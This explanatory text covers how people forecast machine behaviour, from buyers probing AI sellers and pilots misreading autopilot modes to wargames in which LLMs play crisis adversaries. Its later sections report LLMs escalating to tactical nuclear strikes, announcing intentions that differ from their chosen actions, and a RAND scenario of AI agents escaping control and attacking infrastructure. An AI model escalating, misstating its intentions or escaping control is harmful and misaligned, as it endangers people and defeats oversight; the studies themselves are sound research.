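Holding firm is a *diagnostic test*, an action chosen because the rival explanations predict different responses. The buyer might judge that a seller that reciprocates has only a 20% chance of conceding to someone who has not moved, while a seller on a schedule still has a 90% chance. The probability of seeing a concession is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the seller does concede, the probability that it follows a schedule is:

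(0.3 × 0.9) / 0.41 ≈ 66%

| Seller's response when the buyer holds firm | Chance of this response | Seller reciprocates | Seller follows a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | 41% | 34% | 66% |
| Does not concede | 59% | 95% | 5% |

The result also improves the buyer's next forecast. Before the test, the buyer should give a 41% chance that the seller will concede to a firm buyer. Afterwards, the forecast for another firm round should be 66% if the seller conceded and 24% if it did not. This lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. A second concession in a row would raise the probability that the seller is following a schedule to about 90%.

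The answer depends heavily on the buyer's estimate of how a reciprocating seller would behave. If such a seller had a 60% chance of conceding to a firm buyer, a concession would raise the probability that the seller is following a schedule only to 39%. The test can also mislead a buyer who hasn't considered every explanation for a concession. An LLM that concedes to almost everyone would look like it was following a schedule, and so would a seller that lowered its price because another customer had just dropped out. The seller might also end the negotiation if the buyer holds firm.

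### Signals with no goal behind them

Reverse appraisal assumes that a goal produced the emotion an AI shows. A serious objection is that a designer can give an AI any emotional display they like. Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance directly, for example at 50 out of 100 each, to study how they affect negotiations. Such an agent can stay warm towards a hostile opponent and start its next negotiation unaffected by the last one. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that its apparent warmth need not reflect any stable disposition.

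Operators also have a reason to make a seller seem warm whatever price it is aiming for. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warmth was associated with better results on every main measure. If tough and flexible sellers are equally likely to sound friendly, a friendly reply doesn't help the buyer tell which kind they are facing.

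People fake emotions too, and Gratch and de Melo note that this can backfire. But a person who is pretending still has feelings that may show, while an AI seller's expressions may never have had any connection to its goals. A designer could create that connection, and Gratch and de Melo suggest using appraisal theory to turn a machine's goals into expressions that people can read easily. This would make the expressions useful to a buyer, but the buyer can't see whether a particular operator has done it.

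The same objection applies to concessions. A seller can open at an inflated price to leave room for them, so a drop from $34.99 to $32.50 may have been planned and does not show that the seller is generous or under pressure. But an offer, unlike a display of emotion, commits the seller. An offer of $32.50 shows that the seller will accept that price, whatever its reasons, unless its operator revokes the deal.

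A buyer who deals with the same AI seller repeatedly can check whether the emotions it expresses predict its behaviour by recording what it does after each one. If the seller concedes just as often after sounding reluctant as after sounding pleased, the buyer can ignore its tone and look only at the prices.

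## When automation surprises the people who operate it

Pilots still mispredict what an autopilot will do, even though its makers publish manuals and airlines train pilots to use it. These mistakes don't involve deception or conflicting aims, so they show how hard it is just to predict a complicated machine.

### Modes and mode errors

A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input. With caps lock on, for example, the "a" key produces a capital letter. A *mode error* is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

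Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that this idea, which came from work on devices such as word processors, needs extending for modern aircraft. A word processor changes modes only when its user does something, but an airliner's automation also changes modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the aircraft's speed within safe limits. The aircraft can therefore be in the wrong mode without the pilot having touched anything, so the pilot has to predict mode changes as well as remember them.

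The same action can also have different effects at different moments. An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its autopilot entered a mode called "open descent", which ignores any altitude limits the crew have programmed. Sarter and Woods describe three ways to activate it. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot probably did not realise the aircraft was that close. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew did not work out what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

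An *automation surprise* happens when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. According to *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), the surprise begins only when the crew notice something odd, and by then the aircraft may have been behaving differently from what they expect for a while.

### What pilots could not predict

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the type in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The aircraft's flight management system is a computer that can fly it along a programmed route. The researchers built the trip around situations in which earlier observations suggested that pilots misunderstood this system.

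Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. An autothrottle sets engine power automatically. Below 64 knots, this one would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know why it was needed.

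Pilots also had trouble getting out of the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven didn't know how to do it, and only three knew all three ways. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared.

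These failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers deliberately chose unusual situations. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. This routine success helps explain how the gaps had lasted, since a pilot who sticks to a few familiar methods seldom meets a case that would expose a mistake. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots were probably overconfident, because the participants had more trouble in the simulator than pilots' survey answers suggested.

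In the debriefing, three pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, but they had not applied this knowledge when asked to abandon a take-off. Testing their predictions in the cockpit revealed this problem, which a written test would have missed.

### How often automation surprises pilots

In a survey that Earl Wiener published in 1989, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods got similar answers from 135 pilots of the 737-300, and asked them to describe what had happened. Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic the computer used to plan and fly a descent. In one case, air traffic control had held a crew at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started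 down, it stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded.

A later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots suggests that such surprises are common but mostly harmless. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) estimated that each pilot had about three a year, and that fewer than one in ten of these surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

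*Models of Automation Surprise* uses the same survey to compare two theories of what causes the surprises. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The paper favours the second theory, partly because 89% of pilots had noticed their latest surprise without help from an alarm or a colleague. But a survey can count only the surprises that somebody noticed and survived, so it provides little evidence of how often a mismatch goes undetected.

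Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation. The paper interprets this as a sign that they corrected their understanding instead, but pilots who learned nothing could have given the same answer. The pilots attributed nearly two thirds of the surprises at least partly to a system malfunction. Because aircraft systems rarely fail, the paper suggests that most of these systems were probably working as designed and that the pilots had misunderstood them, though the survey could not confirm this. If the paper is right, many pilots who blamed a fault missed a chance to correct their mental model.

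### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second.

The A320's autopilot had one knob and one small window for two ways of controlling a descent. Pilots used a single button to switch between flight path angle mode, where they set an angle in degrees, and vertical speed mode, where they set a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains that the window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, with a label nearby for the active mode.

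The difference is large. An aircraft's rate of descent is its speed along its path multiplied by the sine of the descent angle. At 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet per minute, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives:

14,700 × sin(3.3°) ≈ 850 feet per minute

The other reading of the same two digits gives a descent almost four times as fast.

The crew had planned to approach from the other direction, but changed their plan to avoid a delay and accepted radar guidance from the controller. While flying away from the airport to line up, the captain correctly calculated that the new approach needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to angle mode before the final turn. The captain may have put off switching because the same button also changed how the autopilot steered, and the existing setting made it easier to follow the controller's headings.

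The turn put the aircraft to one side of the approach path, in cloud and darkness, and both pilots concentrated on correcting its position. The descent began at the right distance from the airport, but the aircraft was soon falling at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain in less than a minute.

For the first 26 seconds the aircraft was not yet below the correct path, so the crew could not detect the problem from its height. But the vertical speed needle went to the end of its scale and turned amber, the nose was unusually low, and the aircraft sped up. The captain noticed the speed and extended the airbrakes, but this did not explain why the aircraft had sped up. About 15 seconds before impact he said they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was reporting that they had nearly reached the approach path, and the crew turned their attention back to steering. The aircraft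 had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require.

### What investigators could not settle

The commission was almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but it could not establish why the captain had commanded such a steep descent. It considered two explanations quite probable. He may have forgotten to press the mode button, or pressed a similar one that switched the altitude display between feet and metres, and so believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. Or he may have known that it was in vertical speed mode and dialled in the number from his briefing out of habit.

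These explanations imply different gaps in his mental model. In the first, he was wrong about which mode the autopilot was in. In the second, he knew the mode but not what his number meant in it. In either case he could have understood how the two modes worked, so explaining them better might not have helped.

The commission thought a fault in the button or in the transmission of the number very improbable, but could not rule it out. Reported incidents suggested that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, a crew made this kind of mode mistake and did not notice it for some time. In 1.4 million flying hours up to the end of 1992, A320 operators had found one fault that corrupted the number. The mistake was therefore about 14 times as common as the fault, although a single case gives only a rough rate. A corrupted number would also have had to match the 3.3 in the briefing by coincidence.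 A button that failed to respond is harder to dismiss because it requires no such coincidence.

Nothing on board recorded what the window showed. The commission blamed the crew's failure to notice the descent on several things, including poor cross-checking, little communication and displays that did not draw attention to an error. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, so the same setting would appear as "-3300".

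Seven weeks before the accident, the captain had reported that another A320's descent rate increased to 5,000 feet per minute as the autopilot was levelling it off. He took over and flattened out the descent. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but found no explanation. He had been watching for the aircraft to level off when he caught that descent, but was watching something else when he missed the one in the accident.

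### Asiana 214: a wrong rule

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, was too high as it approached the runway in clear weather. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down faster. It began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set on the autopilot. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing.

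He reacted quickly by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", in which it does not control speed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he believed that the automation would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and that a "wake-up" feature would in any case keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The autothrottle had such a feature, but it did not work in hold mode. Other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle.

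His mental model was therefore missing an exception to a rule that was usually true. A pilot could have seen the protection work in other modes and become more confident in it each time, without learning anything about hold. The displays showed the mode and the falling airspeed, and the levers stayed at idle, all of which was evidence against his prediction. But the displays did not indicate that hold removed the protection, so he could have read them correctly and still made the wrong prediction.

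The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing too late. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it also listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as contributing factors. The manual is part of what Norman called the system image, which partly produced the pilot's false belief.

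### The 737 MAX: a missing system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

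Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed and could not have asked which mode it was in or when it would act. They did not consider the correct explanation for the plane's behaviour, just as Kasparov did not consider a bug as the explanation for Deep Blue's.

The crew had evidence of a pattern. The nose kept going down, and the wheels beside the pilots' seats turned as the tail moved. The captain stopped and reversed the tail's movement by pressing the trim switches on the control column, but it began again a few seconds after he let go. It also stopped while the flaps were extended. An engineer who knew about MCAS could have identified it from these facts, but the crew had to interpret them while a stall warning shook the controls and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

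A day earlier, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed. They only needed to predict that the tail would keep moving while the motor had power. This rough model was enough because it included the motor, which they could control.

Knowing about the system was not enough for the second crew. After the first crash, Boeing and US regulators had told airlines what the software would do and how to respond, but this did not prepare the pilots for the force they would need to undo its effects. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

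### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Analysts can find some automation surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. They draw the machine as a *state diagram*, with a circle for each mode and an arrow for each event that moves the machine from one mode to another. They then draw the user's mental model, which is usually simpler, in the same way. A computer runs the two diagrams side by side and searches for any sequence of events after which they no longer match.

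In vertical speed mode, the 737-300's autopilot holds the rate of climb the pilot has chosen. In level change mode, it holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The pilot can select either mode, but the autopilot also switches automatically from vertical speed to level change if the chosen climb is so steep that the aircraft slows down too much. When Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots what happens in this situation, all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got it wrong.

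Suppose a pilot knows about the buttons but not about the automatic switch, and does not notice the change on the display.

| Event | Autopilot's actual mode | Mode in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Aircraft slows to the limit | Level change | Vertical speed |
| Pilot selects level change | Level change | Level change |

Two modes in each diagram give four possible combinations, two of which are harmless because the modes match. The computer checks whether any sequence of events can lead to either of the other two. It finds that one event, the aircraft slowing to the limit, leaves the autopilot in level change while the pilot still believes it is in vertical speed. The opposite mismatch cannot occur, because only a button that the pilot knows about moves the autopilot from level change to vertical speed.

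During the mismatch, the pilot's forecasts are wrong. A pilot who had set a climb of 3,000 feet per minute with 6,000 feet to go would expect it to take two minutes, but if the autopilot can climb at only 1,500 feet per minute while holding the speed, it will take four. The mismatch can also disappear before it does any harm, as the last row of the table shows. A pilot who happened to press the level change button would be right again and would never learn of the hidden transition.

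In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann distinguish three kinds of event by what the user can perceive. The automatic switch in the example above is *unobserved*, so the machine changes state but the pilot's model of it does not. If a distinctive chime accompanied the switch and the pilot knew what it meant, the event would be *observed*, and the pilot's model would change too. If the same chime also sounded for something harmless, the event would be *masked*, and the pilot would know only that one of two things had happened.

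The two researchers then check that the machine never does something the user's model does not include, and that no combination of states is an error for the task. A user's model can pass these checks and still be much simpler than the machine. For example, a pilot does not need to distinguish two modes that behave identically in every way that matters to the flight.

The computer scientist John Rushby used a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a diagram can reach, to look for such disagreements. He applied it to a known surprise in the MD-88 airliner. A pilot sets a target altitude, and the autopilot prepares to level off there. Near the target, the autopilot switches by itself to a "capture" mode. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves capture mode and no longer has an instruction to level off. The pilot hasn't changed the target altitude and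 expects the aircraft to level off there, but it keeps climbing.

An expert can find one such case by hand, but ten subsystems with three modes each have 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations, and a computer can check them all. Designers can then change the automation, add a signal or teach pilots about the transition, and run the comparison again to see whether the disagreement is gone.

### What the comparison assumes

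The result is reliable only if both diagrams are accurate. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as proving whether a suitably scaled model of a system has a given property. The proof applies to the model, which can differ from the real machine. The user's diagram is harder to get right, because researchers have to infer it from manuals, training or interviews, and different pilots will have different gaps in their knowledge.

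Operators can also miss information that is displayed to them. At Strasbourg the active mode was displayed throughout the descent, so the crew could always have known it, but the aircraft still crashed. An analyst who assumed that pilots notice every displayed change would have overlooked the possibility that a busy pilot misses a small label.

Cockpit automation is also an unusually favourable case for prediction. Engineers wrote down its rules, though some of those rules did not reach the pilots, and the manufacturer and the crew both want the plane to land safely. Airbus therefore had a reason to make its display clearer after the Strasbourg crash. A company that runs an AI sales agent may have no such reason to make the agent's behaviour clearer to customers.

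There may be no diagram of a language model's modes to compare, because nobody has written a complete list of them or of what switches the model between them. The software around the model can still contain rules that work like modes. An operator might instruct a model acting as a seller to stop making concessions after the tenth message. A buyer who had always closed deals within nine messages would have predicted the seller correctly every time, and would have no warning that this hidden transition would make those predictions fail in a longer negotiation.

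## Judging an AI's intentions in crisis wargames

A government in a military crisis has no manual for its rival's AI, not even an incomplete one like those Boeing and Airbus publish for their autopilots. The rival may also want the government to misjudge what the AI will do. Researchers use *wargames* to study how people handle this problem. Players in a wargame make decisions for one side of an invented conflict.

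### What a wargame can show

Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so no records show how leaders behave in one. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames partly fill this gap because they show how people reason under pressure with incomplete information. Organisers can observe which intelligence the players ignore and how a group sways its members, and can ask the players about their reasons afterwards.

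A wargame cannot show how often real leaders would make the same choices as the players. Players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson point out that games encourage them to act where real leaders might wait. Human players are also expensive, so organisers can usually run a game only a few times.

Many games are also poor tests of how well people predict AI. If the organisers script the rival's moves or describe an imaginary AI, they can learn what players infer about it, but not whether the players are right. To check that, the organisers need a real AI system that chooses its own moves.

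### Autonomy settings as signals

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame involving AI and autonomous military systems. To show resolve, players changed how much their systems could do without human approval. If a ship's defences will fire automatically, for example, a rival cannot hope that a nervous commander will hold back.

An autonomy setting works as a signal only if the rival notices it, believes it and knows how the machine behaves under it. The setting is a mode, and pilots misjudge modes on their own aircraft even with a display in front of them, which a rival lacks. A switch to greater autonomy might also mean that the commander is preparing an attack or expects to lose radio contact with the machines, and the rival would forecast different behaviour in each case.

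The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. One likely reason is that people need time to decide whether a first shot was a mistake, and fast machines can exchange several more in that time. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Each side would then have to predict how the other's people will interpret its machines and how the other's machines will interpret its people. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these problems can arise but not how often.

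### When a rival's AI is unknown

*Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, whose ally was in a dispute at sea with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it. Unknown to the players, Purple's moves followed the same script of growing violence for both groups.

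In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful the responses were overall. In both groups, more than 60% of players combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. In later rounds, the groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

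In discussion, players who lacked information about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact than players who had it, partly to find out how Purple was using it. They also chose mid-level responses more often (60% of their choices, against 36% for the informed players), which CSIS interprets as a way of testing Purple. When Purple launched widespread conventional strikes in the third round, they responded significantly more aggressively than the informed players, though without nuclear weapons. They argued that a strong response would prevent a larger war.

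CSIS takes the lack of a difference in the first round as evidence that AI does not make crises inherently more dangerous, but 29 players are too few to rule out even large effects. If the groups had 14 and 15 members and about half of each chose an option, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 36 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a true difference of 30 points. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

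The significant result in the third round calls for similar caution. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if the information about AI had no effect, six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The experiment also varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how capable that AI was. Because Purple followed a script, players who tested it with a stronger response could not have learned anything about its AI.

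### An LLM in Russia's place

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, chose Russia's moves against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the NATO players had to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

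When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. It also ordered staged media footage and underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found its behaviour coherent over the five turns and recognised the mixture of legal argument, economic pressure and deniable force.

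The experts also found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted, though they would expect the Kremlin to do so at times. This was probably in part because its instructions penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The game is therefore weak evidence of how cautious the same model would be without that penalty.

Participants struggled to work out what the AI was trying to achieve. It proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, for example, which did not seem to serve any Russian aim. Wolfe points out that the instructions gave the AI priorities and weights for different Russian institutions, but no specific objective. There may have been no hidden aim for the attachés to discover, just as a chatbot playing twenty questions may answer without having chosen an object. Wolfe recommends giving future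 AI players a clear objective and asking them to explain why they rejected other options, although these explanations may not be true.

Participants also complained that the AI kept up measured pressure whatever NATO did. This consistency is a weakness in a simulation of Russia, but it would make the AI easier to predict. A forecast of another moderate step on several fronts would probably have been accurate. An expert who relied on knowledge of the Kremlin might have done worse, by expecting nuclear threats that never came. The organisers assessed how closely the AI resembled Russia, which is different from how well the players could predict it.

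### An attack by an unknown AI

In another set of RAND exercises, the players did not know at first whether they were facing an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Across the four runs, 50 participants, including current and former US officials and policy analysts, played senior advisers to the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

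The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI that had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

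Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Players were more willing to take aggressive or disruptive action when they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

In the second half of the game, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks around the world. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. Players said they needed a better understanding of what such an AI might want, partly so they could try to communicate with it. They also wanted experts who could analyse an AI system quickly. Copies of the agents might have helped these experts more than a theory of their motives, because the experts could have run the copies under different conditions and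 observed how the copies behaved.

None of these four games is known to have scored its players' forecasts. CSIS asked players to rate the risk of escalation, but the rival's moves were scripted, so they could not be used to check the ratings. The organisers of the Arctic game could have asked each attaché to estimate the probability of, say, a ban on oil exports before every Russian move. Without such forecasts, the games show what experienced people want to know about a rival's AI, but not whether that information would help them predict what the AI will do.

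### Comparing experts with simulated experts

Another approach is to give people and LLMs the same crisis and compare their decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models, which simulated similar teams. The experts and the models never played each other. The crisis involved American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and teams chose from 21 possible actions over two moves.

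GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure. A forecaster who expected GPT-4o to act like the experts would have misjudged how often it chose 12 of the 21 actions.

A conciliatory first move was also a weaker sign of a conciliatory second move from some models than from people. Of the human teams that began aggressively, 94% made an aggressive second move, compared with 65% of those whose first move was conciliatory. For GPT-4o the figures were 100% and 86%, so someone who saw it begin peacefully should still have expected aggression next.

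Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath also made no significant difference to what the team did. But asking a model to write out the team's discussion before deciding generally led to more aggressive choices than asking for the decision directly. A rival would have to predict the model's behaviour without knowing which method was used.

Newer models have long replaced all three, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have had models play each other over many turns and examined how stable their decisions are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, can change a model's decision, so it uses repeated runs and randomises the order of the possible answers. A forecast based on a single run could therefore be wrong even if the forecaster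 had the rival's actual model.

### Scoring one AI's forecasts of another

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, scored forecasts made by AI models rather than people. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

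Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. A forecast's error is the distance on this scale between the predicted action and the actual one.

| Forecaster | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6 points too high |
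| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 43 points too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 55 points too high |

The errors are hard to interpret because the numbers are unevenly spaced. Limited economic sanctions score 20 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a forecast that confused them would be only 80 points out. Near the top of the scale, neighbouring actions are more than 80 points apart. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. The models stated high, medium or low confidence in each forecast, but the scores measure only how far off the forecasts were, not whether that confidence was justified.

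Some of the worst forecasts came from relying on an opponent's record when a deadline was close. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, but it was losing and the game would end on turn 20. Gemini had information about the deadline but still based its forecast on the earlier turns, and predicted an all-out conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed area.

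GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak escalation score rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as threats to a state's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a forecaster who had seen only the games without deadlines would have had little warning of how GPT-5.2 would behave in the others.

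### Why the models escalated

Payne's games attracted attention mainly because the models used nuclear weapons so often. At least one side threatened or prepared to use them in every game, and in 95% of games at least one side used tactical ones. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those cases a simulated accident escalated a choice by GPT-5.2 that was already extreme.

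Payne attributes the results partly to differences between the models. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never escalated past announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training on human feedback, and that this restraint weakens when defeat looks certain.

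Panda and Reddie point to the text that models learn from, where writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve but contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private meetings, so a model trained on public documents would learn their threats but not their doubts.

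League and Dawson suspect that the design of the game affects the results, because the AI players in their border crisis used nuclear weapons only after one side had an explicit objective. Until then, the players had set their own aims, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The first version of the game included nuclear test explosions as a show of strength, which would count as nuclear signalling on Payne's scale, so the two studies' results differ more on the use of nuclear weapons than on threats.

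Payne's instructions discouraged backing down. In one scenario, Payne told the models that weakness would cause allies to defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The rules also gave territory to the side that took the more escalatory action. But GPT-5.2 showed restraint under some of these instructions and Claude did not, so the game cannot be the only cause of the escalation.

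Other studies also point to more than one cause. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated, and that the one without training on human feedback escalated most. This fits Panda and Reddie's explanation, with later training moderating what a model learned from text.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The rules were the same in both languages, so game design cannot explain the difference. But the rules made a nuclear launch the winning move and ruled out retaliation, so a high launch rate in that game is not evidence of a general bias towards nuclear war. The simulations in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* followed a different pattern from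 Payne's. Stalemates and pauses were common, and nuclear use usually remained limited.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A few runs of each version cannot settle whether the versions differ. Suppose League and Dawson ran two versions three times each, and nuclear use occurred in all three runs of one version and none of the other. If the versions were equivalent and three of the six runs ended in nuclear use, all three would come from the same version by chance one time in ten.

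They propose a larger experiment with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. Half the games would give the players a goal, and half would let them set their own. Within each half, some games would offer a menu of moves and others would let the players write freely. With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be at most about 14 percentage points. The experiment could also show whether being given a goal matters more when there is a menu.

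This would measure the effect of game design, but it could not separate the effects of a model's later training from those of the text it first learned from. Researchers could separate them by also retraining copies of a model whose weights are public.

| Possible cause | What researchers would vary | What they would keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Game design | Goals and the format of moves | Model and scenario |
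| Later training | Whether a copy receives training on human feedback | Original text-trained model and game |
| Training text | Whether extra texts describe restraint or an unrelated subject | Model, amount of extra training and game |

If training on texts about restraint reduced nuclear use more than the same amount of training on an unrelated subject such as gardening, that would support Panda and Reddie's explanation. The causes could also work together. For example, a model might escalate only when it has a goal, because that is how states with such goals behave in the texts it learned from.

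The cause of escalation matters for forecasting because it determines what an outsider should look for. Intelligence about the instructions a rival gives its model would be most valuable if goals drive escalation, but knowing which model the rival uses would help more if models differ consistently whatever the game.

League and Dawson also found that a model may repeat history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. A forecaster who knew the history could have predicted the invasion without any theory of the model's intentions.

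### Accident or attack

Robot Insurgency players wanted a way to tell whether an AI had caused harm by accident. People may be inclined to see harm as deliberate even when it was not the aim. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe had people read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he does not care about the environment at all. Of these readers, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little.

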